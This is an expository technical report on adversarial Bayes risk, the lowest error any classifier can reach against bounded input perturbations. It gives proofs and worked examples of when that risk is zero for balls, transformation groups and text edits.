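# Adversarial Bayes risk and when it is zero

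## What is the adversarial Bayes risk?

The adversarial Bayes risk is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve on a given problem when an adversary may alter each input before classification. The alterations must stay within limits fixed in advance, such as a small maximum change to each pixel of an image. The risk depends only on the data distribution and the permitted alterations, so no training method, network design or amount of training data can lower it.

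Interest in the adversarial Bayes risk grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a panda. Adding noise too faint for a person to notice makes a neural network that had classified the picture correctly output "wombat". Such a failure may be a fault of the model that better training could fix, or it may be unavoidable because examples of the two classes lie so close together that the permitted changes can make them identical. The adversarial Bayes risk measures how much of the error is unavoidable.

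### Classification without an adversary

The ordinary problem starts from a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y its label. The input need not determine the label. Petersen and Zech use a database of coffees as their running example, in which two colleagues may taste the same brand and score it differently. A classifier f is a function from inputs to labels, and the 0-1 loss charges it 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its average loss, the risk, is then simply its probability of error:

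R(f) = P[f(x) ≠ y].

The standard Bayes risk R* is the infimum (greatest lower bound) of R(f) over all measurable classifiers f. Measurability ensures that the probabilities that define R(f) exist.

The best classifier here is easy to find if we know D. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, and let η(x) be the probability that the label is 1 given the input x. Predicting 1 at x is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and predicting 0 is wrong with probability η(x). Since the prediction at x doesn't affect the loss at any other input, the best rule picks the more likely label at each x separately. If 70 per cent of the examples at some x have label 1, the rule predicts 1 there and is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Averaging min(η(x), 1 − η(x)) over the inputs gives R*. The same rule is best with more than two labels, and R* is zero exactly when x determines the label for almost every x.

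### Perturbation maps and robust risk

A perturbation map U assigns to each input x a set U(x) of inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) give the standard choice for images in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, where U(x) contains every image whose pixel values all lie within a small radius of those of x. U(x) need not be a ball of this kind. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) require only that U(x) never be empty, and they allow the altered inputs to belong to a different space from the originals.

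The robust risk of a classifier is the probability that the adversary can make it err:

R_U(f) = P[f(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x)].

An example counts as correct only if f gives the label y on the whole of U(x). The adversary knows the classifier, the input and the label, and picks the worst substitute. The adversarial Bayes risk is the infimum over all measurable classifiers:

R*_U = inf R_U(f).

Both formulas hold for any number of labels. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, call R*_U the "adversarial Bayes risk", while Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, call it the "optimal adversarial risk" or "optimal robust risk". A classifier whose robust risk equals R*_U is an adversarial Bayes classifier. The section on the best robust classifier covers whether one exists.

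If U(x) = {x}, the adversary cannot change the input, so R*_U is the standard Bayes risk R*. Enlarging the sets U(x) cannot lower any classifier's robust risk, so it cannot lower the infimum R*_U either. Hence R*_U is at least R* whenever each U(x) contains x, which Pydi and Jog prove for balls. R*_U also has an upper bound. If a classifier always predicts the most common label, the adversary cannot change its prediction, and it errs only on examples with other labels. R*_U is therefore at most the share of those examples, which is 1/2 for two equally common classes.

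The infimum is over all measurable classifiers, which matters when comparing papers. A learner's risk is usually compared with the lowest risk in a restricted hypothesis class H, such as linear classifiers or networks of one architecture. Hanneke and Shaeiri accordingly use the lowest robust risk within H, which is never smaller than R*_U and can be much larger. For example, a curved boundary may have zero robust risk on a problem where every straight line does badly.

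The definition also has a technical problem. The set of inputs x for which some z in U(x) fools f may not be measurable, even when f is, and then its probability is undefined. Awasthi and colleagues solve this for balls by using a larger family of sets, the universal σ-algebra, which is closed under widening a set by r. Pydi and Jog instead let the adversary choose substitutes by a random rule that is measurable by construction.

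Many perturbations come more naturally as transformations: rotate the image by up to ten degrees, shift it by two pixels, change its brightness. A set G of transformations gives the perturbation map

U(x) = {τ(x) : τ in G}.

If G consists of all shifts by vectors of length at most r, the perturbation set of x is the ball of radius r around x. The adversary may use a different τ on each example, because the robust risk counts an example as an error if any τ in G makes the classifier get it wrong. An adversary who had to use the same τ on every example would be weaker. Transformations are as general as perturbation maps, since any map U can be obtained by letting G be the set of all functions that send each x to some member of U(x).

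The class of perturbations U is fixed before learning begins and is the same for every classifier. The adversary's choice from U(x) may depend on f, but the set U(x) itself may not. Otherwise the infimum would compare classifiers that had faced different adversaries, and a low risk might only mean that the adversary was weak.

### Why choosing point by point fails

With an adversary, predicting the more likely label at each x no longer gives the best classifier. The loss at x depends on the predictions throughout U(x), so changing the prediction at one point changes the loss at every input the adversary can move there.

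Awasthi and colleagues put this in terms of sets. Let U(x) be the ball of radius r, let A be the region where the classifier outputs 1, and let B be the rest. Widen both regions by r, to A^r and B^r. The robust risk is the average over x of

(1 − η(x)) · 1[x in A^r] + η(x) · 1[x in B^r],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Without an adversary r is 0, the regions do not overlap, and exactly one of the two terms counts at each x. With r above 0 the widened regions overlap in a band along the decision boundary. Both terms count there, they add up to 1, and the classifier errs for certain whatever the label. So the boundary itself has a cost, namely the amount of data near it, and no inspection of single points will reveal that cost.

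A simple example shows how the pointwise rule can fail against an adversary. Suppose that 60 per cent of examples are at x = 0 with label 1, the other 40 per cent are at x = 0.1 with label 0, and the adversary can move any input by up to 0.1. The pointwise rule makes no errors on unaltered data, but it errs on every example against the adversary, because the adversary can move each group to the other's position. The constant classifier with output 1 errs only on the 40 per cent. No classifier does better, because the adversary can move both groups to the same point, where any label is wrong for one of them. The Bayes risk R* is therefore 0 and the adversarial Bayes risk R*_U is 0.4. Examples with different labels are said to be in conflict if their perturbation sets share a point, as they do here.

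Another weakness of the pointwise rule is that it doesn't determine how to label inputs where there are no data, and the adversary can move inputs there. A construction by Petersen and Zech shows how severe this problem can be, and it has a simple version in the plane. Suppose the data are spread evenly along a horizontal segment from −1 to 1, with label 1 to the right of the middle and label 0 to the left. A vertical line through the middle separates the labels. So does an almost horizontal line through the same point, tilted so slightly that the ends of the segment are only 0.05 away from it. Both classifiers make no errors on unaltered data, and both are pointwise optimal. But if the adversary can move inputs by up to 0.1 in any direction, it can cause errors on all of the data with the tilted line, compared with a tenth of the data with the vertical line.

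### Three conventions for counting an error

The robust risk defined above compares the prediction on the altered input with the label of the original. Other papers compare that prediction with something else, often without saying so, and this choice changes when the risk is zero. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares the alternatives. Suppose for now that a function c gives every input its true label, and let x′ be the altered version of x.

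- Corrupted instance: an error is f(x′) ≠ c(x), judged against the original label.
- Error region: an error is f(x′) ≠ c(x′), judged against the true label of the altered input.
- Prediction change: an error is f(x′) ≠ f(x), whether or not either prediction is right.

Suppose a clinic defines fever as a temperature of 38.0 °C or more, the classifier applies this rule, and an adversary changes a reading of 37.9 to 38.1. Under the corrupted-instance convention, the classifier errs because the patient had no fever and the output is now "fever". Under the error-region convention, there is no error because 38.1 is a fever. Under the prediction-change convention, there is an error because the output changed. The original label is the right standard if somebody tampered with the thermometer, since the patient's condition is unchanged, but the new label is the right one if the patient's temperature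 really rose.

Under the error-region convention, the true labelling function has zero risk for any perturbation map, as Pydi and Jog point out, so the question of when the lowest possible risk is zero becomes trivial. Petersen and Zech define adversarial examples in a similar way and conclude that if the data cover every meaningful input, a classifier that picks the more likely label everywhere has no adversarial examples. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) also notes that the error-region risk usually cannot be measured in practice, because labels for altered inputs are rarely available.

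Counting changes of prediction makes zero cheaper still. Any constant classifier achieves it, including one that tells every feverish patient to go home.

Under the corrupted-instance convention, the adversarial Bayes risk is zero only if some classifier can give the correct label throughout the perturbation sets of almost all examples. Whether one can depends on the data, specifically on how the classes lie relative to U. Even the true labelling function can have a risk above zero, as the clinic's rule does if many patients have temperatures near 38. The convention also needs no function c, because predictions are compared with the label y that came with x, even where labels are partly random. For both reasons, this report uses the convention to define R_U and R*_U.

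If no permitted alteration changes the true label, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks are equal for every classifier, and the prediction-change count matches them on inputs that f classifies correctly. Small changes to photographs usually preserve the true label, which may be why so much experimental work could leave the definition implicit.

### A worked example

Let class 0 be uniform on [0, 1] and class 1 uniform on [1 + g, 2 + g], with a gap of width g between them. The classes are equally common, and the adversary may move any input by up to r, so U(x) is the interval [x − r, x + r]. The standard Bayes risk is zero because any threshold in the gap separates the classes.

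A classifier with threshold t outputs 1 when x ≥ t and 0 otherwise. A class 0 example at x fails if the adversary can push it up to t, that is, if x ≥ t − r, so the share of class 0 that fails is 1 + r − t. A class 1 example fails if x − r < t, so the share of class 1 that fails is t + r − 1 − g. Each share is set to 0 if its formula is negative and to 1 if it is above 1, and the robust risk is half the sum of the two shares.

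If r is at most g/2, a threshold in the middle of the gap makes both shares zero. If r is larger, no threshold does. Moving t to the right spares class 0 exactly as much as it harms class 1, so as long as both shares lie between 0 and 1 the threshold drops out:

½ · [(1 + r − t) + (t + r − 1 − g)] = r − g/2.

Moving t beyond that range leaves one share at 0 while the other keeps growing, until the classifier is in effect constant and its risk is 1/2. The best threshold therefore has risk max(0, r − g/2) for r up to (1 + g)/2, where the risk reaches 1/2, and risk 1/2 for all larger r. No classifier of any other shape does better; the proof is in the section on non-zero risk. The theorem on uniform distributions in Pydi and Jog has 2r − g instead of r − g/2, because the printed statement omits the factor of one half that their general formula requires for equally common classes.

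With g = 0.2 the numbers are as follows.

| Radius r | Threshold at 1.0 | Threshold at 1.1 | Constant classifier | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At r = 0.1 the two perturbed classes touch at the single point 1.1, and only a threshold exactly there has zero robust risk. A threshold at 1.0 is equally accurate on unaltered data, but the adversary can make it misclassify one example in twenty. At r = 0.15 every threshold from 1.05 to 1.15 has the optimal risk of 0.05. By r = 0.6 all thresholds are equally useless. Beyond that radius, putting the boundary in the middle of the gap is worse than having no boundary and giving every input the same label. Pydi and Jog find the same reversal for two normal distributions of equal variance once r exceeds half the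 distance between their means.

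## When exactly is it zero?

The adversarial Bayes risk is zero exactly when we can get rid of every conflict between differently labelled examples by throwing away examples of total probability zero. To state this precisely, write U(S) for the union of the sets U(x) over all x in S, which is everything the adversary can reach from S. The separation theorem then reads:

R*_U = 0 if and only if each class y has a set S_y that carries all of its probability, and the sets U(S_y) are pairwise disjoint.

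A set S_y carries all the probability of class y if the input of a random example with label y lies in S_y with probability 1. Such a set may leave out some inputs that the class could produce, and sometimes it must for the perturbed sets to be disjoint. In the worked example above with r = 0.1, class 0 is uniform on [0, 1] and class 1 is uniform on [1.2, 2.2]. The inputs 1 and 1.2 conflict because the adversary can move both to 1.1. But the point 1 has probability zero under class 0, so we can drop it. With S_0 = [0, 1) and S_1 = [1.2, 2.2], the perturbed sets are [−0.1, 1.1) and [1.1, 2.3]. They are disjoint, which agrees with the zero risk in the table.

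If R*_U is zero, then some classifier has a robust risk of exactly zero. The proof has to show this because R*_U is an infimum, and an infimum can be zero even when none of the values is zero, as with the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

### Some classifier reaches a zero infimum

Suppose R*_U = 0. Then for every n there is a classifier f_n with R_U(f_n) at most 2^(−n). Let E_n be the event that the adversary can make f_n fail on a random example (x, y). The probabilities of these events add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

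If the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen (the Borel–Cantelli lemma). This holds here because the probability that at least one classifier after the Nth fails on the example is at most 2^(−N), which tends to zero. So for almost every example (x, y) there is an N such that every f_n with n ≥ N gives the label y on all of U(x).

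Let f(z) be the label that the sequence f_1(z), f_2(z), … eventually settles on, or 0 if it never settles. For almost every example the sequence settles on y at each z in U(x), so f is correct throughout U(x), and R_U(f) = 0. The function f is measurable because the set where the sequence settles on a label k is the union over N of the sets where f_n = k for all n ≥ N.

This argument doesn't require U to come from a distance or to be continuous. It also works if the events E_n are not measurable, because it only adds upper bounds on probabilities, and outer probabilities add up in the same way. The speed 2^(−n) matters because if the risks fell only like 1/n, the failures could move across the data repeatedly, so that every example fails infinitely often. When the infimum is zero, we can always choose a sequence whose risks fall fast enough.

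Awasthi and colleagues remark without proof that the adversarial risk "can only be zero if it admits a minimizer". The argument above proves this. Proving that a minimizer exists is harder when the infimum is positive, and their theorem, which is for closed balls, assumes that at least one of the two classes has a probability density. The Borel–Cantelli argument does not work in that case. If every f_n errs on about a fifth of the examples, the errors can keep moving from one part of the data to another as n grows, and the labels at a given z may never converge. The argument also does not show that a minimizer exists within a restricted hypothesis class H, since the limit f may lie outside H even if every f_n is in it.

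### Proof of the separation theorem

Suppose first that R*_U = 0, and take a classifier f with zero robust risk. Let S_y be the set of inputs x for which f gives the label y on all of U(x). Since f has zero robust risk, almost every example (x, y) has x in S_y, so S_y carries all the probability of class y. The sets U(S_0) and U(S_1) are disjoint, because f equals y everywhere on U(S_y) and cannot give two labels to the same point.

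For the converse, suppose we have sets S_y as in the theorem. Let f(z) = y for z in U(S_y), and give every remaining point some fixed label. The sets U(S_y) are disjoint, so no point receives two labels. Almost every example (x, y) has x in S_y, so U(x) lies inside U(S_y), where f is always y. Hence R_U(f) = 0.

The converse leaves a gap, because f is a legitimate classifier only if the sets U(S_y) are measurable, which is not guaranteed. As Awasthi and colleagues point out, adding two measurable sets point by point can produce a non-measurable set, and widening S_y by a ball is an addition of this kind.

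For closed balls in R^d, we can close the gap by shrinking S_y before widening it. Any measurable set in R^d contains compact (closed and bounded) subsets with probability arbitrarily close to its own, a property called inner regularity. So for each m = 1, 2, 3, … we choose a compact set K_m inside S_y that misses at most 1/m of the class's probability, and we replace S_y by the union of all the K_m. The new set still contains all of the class's probability, and because it is smaller it cannot create a new conflict. Widening K_m by a closed ball of radius r gives the set of all sums k + h with k in K_m and h of length at most r. This set is the image of a compact set under addition, which is continuous, so it is compact. U(S_y) is now a countable union of compact sets, so it is a Borel set and f is measurable.

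For open balls, the sets U(S_y) are measurable because any union of open balls is open. If neither argument works for a perturbation map, the theorem still holds when we instead require disjoint measurable sets M_y, with each M_y containing U(S_y). The proof is nearly the same. In one direction, we take M_y to be the set where f = y, and in the other, we define f to equal y on M_y.

The first half of the proof has a similar problem, since S_y might not be measurable. But the examples outside S_y have outer probability zero, so some measurable set of probability zero contains them all, and we can discard that set.

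### Balls of radius r

Let U(x) be the closed ball of radius r around x in some norm on R^d. Then two differently labelled examples conflict exactly when they are at most 2r apart. If they are, their midpoint is within r of both. Conversely, if some point is within r of both, they are at most 2r apart by the triangle inequality. The theorem's condition is therefore that every point of S_0 is more than 2r from every point of S_1.

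The support of a class, the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability, is usually easier to work with. A point belongs to the support if every ball around it has positive probability. Let Δ be the distance between the supports of two classes, the infimum of the distances between a point in one and a point in the other.

If Δ is more than 2r, the supports themselves can serve as S_0 and S_1, and the risk is zero.

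If Δ is less than 2r, the risk is positive, and we can find a lower bound for it. The supports of class 0 and class 1 contain points x_0 and x_1, respectively, at a distance d < 2r. Let m be their midpoint, and let δ = r − d/2. Any class 0 example within δ of x_0 is within d/2 + δ = r of m, so the adversary can move it to m. The adversary can also move any class 1 example within δ of x_1 to m. Whatever label a classifier gives m, it is wrong for one of these two groups, and both groups have positive probability because x_0 and x_1 are in the supports. The smaller of the two probabilities is therefore a lower bound on every classifier's robust risk, and hence on R*_U. In the worked example with r = 0.15, we can take x_0 = 1 and x_1 = 1.2, which gives δ = 0.05. Each group is a twentieth of its class, so the bound is 0.025, half of the true risk of 0.05.

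This second argument requires a midpoint that the adversary can use, and spaces other than R^d may not have one. Suppose inputs are brightness levels that must be whole numbers, even after they are altered, and r = 3.6. Levels 100 and 107 are less than 2r = 7.2 apart, but the adversary can raise 100 only to 103 and lower 107 only to 104, so it can't make them equal. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui et al., 2022) therefore assumes that midpoints exist in its results on optimal attacks. The first argument uses only the triangle inequality, so it holds in any metric space.

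### Classes exactly 2r apart

When Δ = 2r, the risk can be zero or positive. The uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [1.2, 2.2] are exactly 2r apart when r = 0.1, and their risk is zero because the adversary can only move the endpoints 1 and 1.2 to the same point, and these endpoints have probability zero. But if class 0 is always at the point 0 and class 1 is always at the point 2r, the adversary can move both to r. Each point now has all of its class's probability, so the risk is 1/2 when the classes are equally common.

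Δ can also equal 2r without any two points from opposite classes being exactly 2r apart. For example, class 0 could be spread along the whole horizontal axis of the plane, and class 1 could lie on the curve whose height at position t is 2r + 1/(1 + t²). The curve approaches height 2r far out on both sides, so Δ = 2r, but every two points from opposite classes are more than 2r apart, so the risk is zero.

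In a more instructive case, class 0 is uniform on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), class 1 is uniform on the segment from (0, 2r) to (1, 2r), and distance is Euclidean. The example (t, 0) conflicts with exactly one example of the other class, (t, 2r), and the only point within r of both is (t, r). If we draw one example from each class independently, they conflict only if their horizontal positions are equal. This has probability zero, but the risk is not zero.

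It is 1/2. Take any classifier and let T be the set of positions t at which it gives (t, r) the label 1. The adversary can make it fail on every class 0 example with t in T, and on every class 1 example with t outside T. If the classes are equally common, these failures have probability

½ · |T| + ½ · (1 − |T|) = ½,

where |T| is the length of T. No classifier does better than a constant one.

So the condition that independently drawn pairs almost never conflict is too weak. It is necessary, because if S_0 and S_1 exist then two independent draws almost surely land in them and don't conflict. But it can also hold when every example conflicts with exactly one other, as in the segments. To remove all the conflicts there, we would have to discard either (t, 0) or (t, 2r) for each t. The discarded positions on the two segments would have a total length of at least 1, so discarding a set of probability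 zero is not enough.

The independent draw is only one way to pair the classes. Matching each (t, 0) with (t, 2r) also preserves the uniform distribution of each class, but every pair then conflicts. Pairings that preserve both classes' distributions are called couplings, and the formula of Bhagoji and colleagues for the size of the risk uses the worst one.

The segments have high risk because they have no thickness. If we replace the lower segment with a strip from height −h to height 0, with class 0 uniform on it, and keep the upper segment as it is, the risk drops from 1/2 to 0 for any h > 0. Only the top edge of the strip is within 2r of class 1, and we can discard that edge because it has no area.

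The same happens in general. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, states that supports exactly 2r apart give zero risk if the data distribution has a density. It is enough for one class, say class 0, to have a density. Let L be the set of points at distance exactly 2r from the support of class 1. Each x in L has a nearest point s in that support. The open ball of radius 2r around s has x on its edge and contains no point of L, since everything in it is closer than 2r to s. This ball fills at least a fixed share of every small enough ball around x, and L can only occupy the rest. But by the Lebesgue density theorem, a set of positive volume fills nearly all of any small enough ball around almost every one of its points. L therefore has volume zero, and since class 0 has a density, it gives L probability zero. Removing L from the support of class 0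 leaves only points more than 2r from the support of class 1.

When Δ = 2r, a tiny change in the data can make the risk jump. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, give an example with three equally common classes in the plane, each a single point, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They measure distance by adding the horizontal and vertical differences, and they set r = 1. All three points are exactly 2 apart, and the adversary can move all of them to the origin, so the risk is 2/3. If the third point is shifted left by 1/n, the adversary can no longer move it to the same place as either of the others, and the risk is 1/3 for every n.

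Kim and Kwon also show that the risk is upper semicontinuous in the distribution, so such jumps go in only one direction. If a sequence of distributions converges and their risks tend to some value, the limit distribution's risk may be higher than that value but not lower. For example, two point masses at distance 2r + 1/n have zero risk for every n, but in the limit they have risk 1/2. If a distribution has zero risk, distributions close to it have risk close to zero, though not necessarily equal to it.

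Their classifiers may output probabilities instead of a single label, and the loss is then one minus the lowest probability given to the right label anywhere in U(x). Allowing probabilities does not change when the infimum of the risk is zero. A classifier that predicts whichever label has probability above one half, and an arbitrary label where none has, can fail only on examples where the original loss was at least one half. Its risk is therefore at most twice the original risk, so if the original risks tend to zero, the new ones do too.

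### r-separation and ε-realisability

Much of the work on robust learning assumes some version of separation. These versions differ only when classes are exactly 2r apart, where separation depends on whether the balls are open or closed.

In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) use closed balls. They call a distribution r-separated if two sets, one for each class, carry all the probability and every point of one is more than 2r from every point of the other. In R^d this is the condition of the separation theorem, so a distribution is r-separated if and only if R*_U = 0. They note only that r-separation implies that the best possible astuteness (one minus the robust risk) is 1. The converse can fail in the general metric spaces they work in, because two points may have no midpoint, as with the brightness levels.

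Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, require only that classes be at least 2r apart, and they don't say whether their balls are open or closed. Their theorem states that an r-separated distribution has a classifier with astuteness 1 at radius r, and the proof constructs one that gives each input the label of the nearest class. The classifier scores each class by its distance from the input divided by r, then picks the class with the lowest score. An unaltered example has score 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Moving it by at most r changes each score by at most 1, so its own class ends with a score of at most 1 and the others with at least 1.

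That allows a tie, which doesn't determine the label. The theorem as stated is false for closed balls, because two equally likely point masses at distance 2r satisfy the definition and have risk 1/2. It is correct for open balls, because a move shorter than r changes each score by less than 1, so the right class stays strictly ahead.

With open balls, the risk is zero if and only if Δ is at least 2r. Two examples conflict only if they are strictly less than 2r apart, so zero risk means that every point of S_0 is at least 2r from every point of S_1. This inequality is preserved under limits, so it also holds for the supports. For the parallel segments, an adversary who can move inputs by exactly r forces a risk of 1/2, but one who must move them by less than r cannot cause any errors against a horizontal boundary at height r.

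Frank uses closed balls and states the boundary case correctly, with the density assumption. Elsewhere in the same paper, though, Frank writes more loosely that the risk is zero when the supports are at least 2ε apart, where ε is the radius. The two point masses are again a counterexample.

Meunier and colleagues, who also use closed balls, define a distribution to be ε-realisable if its adversarial Bayes risk at radius ε is zero. Despite its name, the property involves no hypothesis class. The definition doesn't mention geometry either, but they explain informally that the classes must be sufficiently separated. By the separation theorem, a distribution on R^d is ε-realisable exactly when it is r-separated in Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's sense with r = ε.

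### What follows from the condition

If x lies in U(x) for every x, then R*_U is at least R*, so the adversarial Bayes risk can be zero only if the standard Bayes risk is also zero. The separation theorem gives the same result under the weaker assumption that U(x) is never empty. An input x in both S_0 and S_1 would put all of U(x) into both U(S_0) and U(S_1), so S_0 and S_1 must be disjoint, and x then determines its label almost surely. The adversarial Bayes risk therefore cannot be zero if there is any randomness in the labels given x. For example, if annotators mislabel one example in a hundred at random, the adversarial Bayes risk on the data as labelled is at least 0.01, however small the perturbations.

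Whether R*_U is zero does not depend on how common each class is, as long as each has positive probability. More generally, if R*_U is zero for one distribution, it is also zero for any other that gives no probability to sets of examples that had none under the first, because the same sets S_y still work.

With finitely many classes, the risk is zero exactly when it is zero for every pair of classes taken alone. If every pair has zero risk, each class has a suitable set for each other class. The intersection of these sets still carries all of the class's probability, because there are only finitely many of them, and the intersections satisfy the theorem for all the classes at once. Meetings of three or more classes therefore affect only the size of a positive risk. In Kim and Kwon's example, two conflicting classes would cause a risk of 1/3, but the classes meet at the origin, which raises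 the risk to 2/3.

Finally, since R*_U never falls when the sets U(x) grow, zero risk for balls of one radius implies zero risk at every smaller radius. There is therefore a critical radius r*, below which the risk is zero and above which it is positive. By the results on supports, r* is half the distance between the two closest classes:

r* = Δ/2,

where Δ is now the smallest distance between the supports of any two classes. (If labels are partly random, two supports meet, r* is 0, and the risk is positive at radius 0 as well.) The value at r* itself depends on the details: it is 0 for the two intervals and 1/2 for the two point masses.

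The critical radius can be 0 even if perfect accuracy is possible without an adversary. If the gap g in the worked example is 0, the intervals are [0, 1] and [1, 2]. A threshold at 1 then makes no errors on unaltered data, but the adversarial Bayes risk is r for every radius r up to 1/2.

The critical radius depends only on the closest pairs of points from different classes, however rare they are, so the risk can stay small beyond it. In the earlier example with intervals [0, 1] and [1.2, 2.2], moving one class 0 example in a thousand to 1.19 leaves the classes 0.01 apart and lowers r* from 0.1 to 0.005. But a threshold at 1.1 misclassifies only the moved examples, which are 0.05% of all the data, so the risk is at most 0.0005 for every radius up to 0.1.

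## How does the answer depend on the class of perturbations?

When the perturbation sets are balls, whether the adversarial Bayes risk is zero depends on the distance between the classes. But the separation theorem is stated in terms of overlap between perturbation sets, not distance, and other perturbations lead to quite different conditions. The condition is simplest for transformations that form a group.

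### Groups of transformations

A set G of transformations is a group if it contains the identity, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in a row. The rotations of the plane about a fixed point form a group. For pixel images this is only approximately true, because rotating them usually requires interpolation, which loses detail. The orbit of x is everything that members of G can turn x into. If the adversary may use any member of G, U(x) is the whole orbit.

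Two orbits are either identical or disjoint. Suppose the orbits of x and x′ share a point z. Then some g in G takes x to z, and some h in G takes x′ to z. Applying g and then the inverse of h takes x to x′, so the two orbits are the same. Two differently labelled examples therefore conflict exactly when they lie in the same orbit.

This gives a formula for the risk as well as a test for zero. Take any classifier f. If f gives two different labels on the same orbit, the adversary can make it fail on every example from that orbit, so giving the whole orbit a single label cannot make things worse. We therefore need to consider only classifiers that are constant on orbits. The adversary cannot change the output of such a classifier, so its robust risk is just its ordinary error. Writing o(x) for the orbit of x, we get

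R*_U = inf P[g(o(x)) ≠ y],

where the infimum is over all rules g that predict a label from an orbit. This is the standard Bayes risk of predicting the label from the orbit alone, and it is zero exactly when the orbit determines the label with probability 1. The relabelled classifier also has to be measurable. For a finite group it is, and for rotations the compact-set argument from the proof of the separation theorem works again, because turning a compact set through every angle gives a compact set.

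Suppose the data are upright printed digits, all ten equally common, in a font whose 9 is exactly its 6 turned upside down. Without an adversary, a classifier can get every digit right. If the adversary may rotate images by any angle, 6 and 9 share an orbit, and the best rule is wrong on half of the examples from that orbit, which make up a fifth of the data, so R*_U is 0.1. If 15 per cent of the digits were 6s and 5 per cent were 9s, the best rule would always answer 6 on this orbit, and the risk would be 0.05. In a font where the 9 has a straight tail and the 6 a curved one, the two digits have different orbits, and the risk is zero. A later section discusses whether people would still call an upside-down 6 a 6 in real data.

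Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, build this kind of zero risk into their model of learning. They call a distribution G-invariant if some function f*, not necessarily in the hypothesis class H, has zero error and is constant on the orbit of almost every input. That is the condition R*_U = 0 for orbits. They assume it throughout the paper and then distinguish three settings by what H contains:

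- Invariantly realizable: some classifier in H has zero error and is constant on the orbits of the data, so the best robust risk within H is also zero.
- Relaxed realizable: some classifier in H has zero error on unaltered data, but it may fail on transformed inputs.
- Agnostic: H may contain no classifier with zero error.

Even in the agnostic setting R*_U is zero, so the word "agnostic" here refers only to H.

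Their bird example shows how much these assumptions can differ. The photographs show land birds on land and water birds on water, and the transformation swaps the background. The bird still determines the label, so R*_U is zero. But suppose H contains only two rules, both based only on the background. The rule "water means water bird" has zero error on the original photographs, but its robust risk is 1 because the adversary can swap every background.

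The same example shows that data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training data with their original labels, can do harm. After augmentation, every bird appears on both backgrounds, and the two rules fit the data equally badly. Without augmentation, a learner finds the right rule from a single photograph.

Shao and colleagues measure success by ordinary error, not robust risk. In the invariantly realizable setting, the number of examples needed for error α grows roughly like d/α, where d is the largest number of inputs from different orbits that H can label in every possible way using classifiers constant on those orbits. d can be far below the usual VC dimension, which counts inputs without regard to orbits. For example, when the inputs form a circle, H contains every labelling, and G contains all rotations, the VC dimension is infinite but d is 1 because there is only one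 orbit. The result also covers transformations that do not form a group, such as crops, as long as they include the identity.

### Balls and limited rotations

Limited transformations usually do not form a group. If the adversary may rotate an image by at most 30 degrees, two permitted rotations can add up to 60 degrees, which exceeds the limit. The perturbation sets of two inputs can then overlap without being equal, and overlap is no longer transitive.

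For example, let r = 1 and consider the inputs 0, 1.5 and 3 on a line, each with a different label and a third of the data. Their perturbation sets are [−1, 1], [0.5, 2.5] and [2, 4]. The middle set overlaps both of the others, but the outer two are disjoint. A classifier can be robustly right at 0 and 3 by switching labels anywhere between 1 and 2, so it fails only at 1.5 and has a risk of 1/3. No classifier does better, because none can be robustly right at both 0 and 1.5. Treating the whole chain as one orbit would give a risk of 2/3 instead. If there were no data at 1.5, the true risk would be 0, but treating the chain as an orbit would give 1/2.

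When the perturbation sets are balls in R^d, requiring a partition of the space never to split a ball would mistakenly rule out every classifier except the constant ones. A chain of short steps, each within a ball, connects any two points, so the only such partition has a single piece.

Rotations up to a fixed angle behave like balls. With a limit of 40 degrees, an image and its copies at 60 and 120 degrees form the same kind of chain. For the font with interchangeable digits, 6 and 9 are 180 degrees apart, but they conflict once the limit reaches 90 degrees, because the adversary can rotate the 6 by 90 degrees one way and the 9 by 90 degrees the other way to get the same image. The risk is 0 below that limit and 0.1 at or above it.

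### Words, edits and patches

One part of the theory is easier for text because there are only countably many possible texts, so we can discard all those of probability zero at once. R*_U is then zero exactly when no two differently labelled examples of positive probability conflict, with no boundary cases. But the distance between two examples can be a poor guide to whether they conflict.

Suppose the adversary may replace any word in a review with a word from a fixed list of substitutes for that word. Two reviews conflict if they have the same length and the adversary can make their words match at every position. "Good hotel" and "bad hotel" differ in only one word, but they do not conflict if the adversary cannot make "good" and "bad" match. "Inexpensive minimalist rooms" and "shoddy rudimentary rooms" differ in two of their three words, but they conflict if the adversary can turn both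 into "cheap basic rooms".

If the adversary can make at most k substitutions per review, whether two reviews conflict depends on which words differ as well as how many. Where the adversary can replace either word directly with the other, one substitution in either review makes that position agree. Where the two words can only be made to agree by replacing both with a third word, both reviews must change. If there are s positions of the first kind and t of the second, the reviews conflict exactly when s + 2t is at most 2k.

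For spelling changes, distance determines which strings conflict if the adversary may insert, delete and replace letters freely. Two strings conflict under up to k such edits exactly when at most 2k edits turn one into the other, because the adversary can then change both into a string midway between them. This rule can fail when the edits are restricted. An adversary who can only insert one letter cannot turn "cat" into "car" or "car" into "cat", but can turn both into "cart". Checking only whether one example can become the other would miss this conflict.

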